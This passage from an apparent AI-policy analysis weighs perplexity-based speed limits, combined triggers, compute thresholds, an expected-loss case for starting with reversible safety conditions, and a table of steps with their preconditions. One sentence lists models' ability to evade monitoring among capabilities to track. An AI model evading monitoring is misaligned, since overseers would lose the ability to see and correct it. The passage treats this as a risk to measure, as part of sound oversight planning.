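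How much a limit would slow AI is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that reasoning models with public weights improve 52% as fast when their perplexity stays the same, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this applied to the leading companies, a one-year limit would set them back about six months, because reinforcement learning and other methods would still supply about half of the usual progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies under a limit would probably put more effort into those other methods.

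The two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki admits that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and would combine it with other measurements. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would most closely watch how much AI speeds up AI research and how monitoring progresses in 2027. A sensible trigger would use perplexity as one of several measures, because a company would find it harder to distort all of them.

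Relying on training compute instead would also have problems. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws on frontier AI, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold that looked strict a few years ago may now miss some of the strongest systems.

### What to do first and what should wait

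A government that expects to revise its package has reason to start with steps it can reverse. In the earlier example, accelerating had an expected loss of 10 if alignment was easy and 45 if it was hard, and safety conditions had 20 and 24. Suppose a government begins with safety conditions, learns within a year whether alignment is hard, and accelerates only if it is easy. If the lost year raises the loss in the easy case from 10 to 13, and there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, the expected loss is 18.5, compared with 22 for keeping the conditions and 27.5 for accelerating at once. Starting with safety conditions is then better than accelerating at once whenever the chance that alignment is hard is above 12.5%. If the government could not revise its choice, that threshold would be 32%.

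This advantage disappears if nobody learns anything during the year, or if companies prevent the government from lifting or keeping the conditions as planned. The opposite order, accelerating first and slowing down later, works only if the effects of accelerating can be undone, and often they can't.

| Step | What is hard to undo | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, evaluators and protection of weights | Very little | Nothing |
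| Tighter chip controls | The rival's effort to make its own chips | A duty on developers to use the extra time for safety |
| Sales of advanced chips to a rival | Chips already delivered | Verified limits on how the buyer uses them |
| Very large sites for frontier training | Debt, and pressure to use the chips | Security standards and monitoring in the permit |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Lost oversight while new rules are missing | Working federal replacements |
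| AI that selects targets | Dependence on the system | A tested way to remove it within hours |
| A national AGI project | Power concentrated in a few people | A statute that protects its safety board and the right to pause |

Waiting for conditions to be met has drawbacks, and supporters of speed can fairly ask how long the wait will last. A condition that nobody is working to meet amounts to a ban. Each condition therefore needs a responsible agency, a budget and a deadline. If the condition hasn't been met by then, Congress must decide whether to extend the wait.

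Reviews also need to keep pace with the technology. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, that length would more than triple between annual reviews of the package, but less than double between reviews held every six months. A trigger that takes effect automatically could cover sudden jumps between reviews, though the government would already need the legal power to act on it when the warning arrives.
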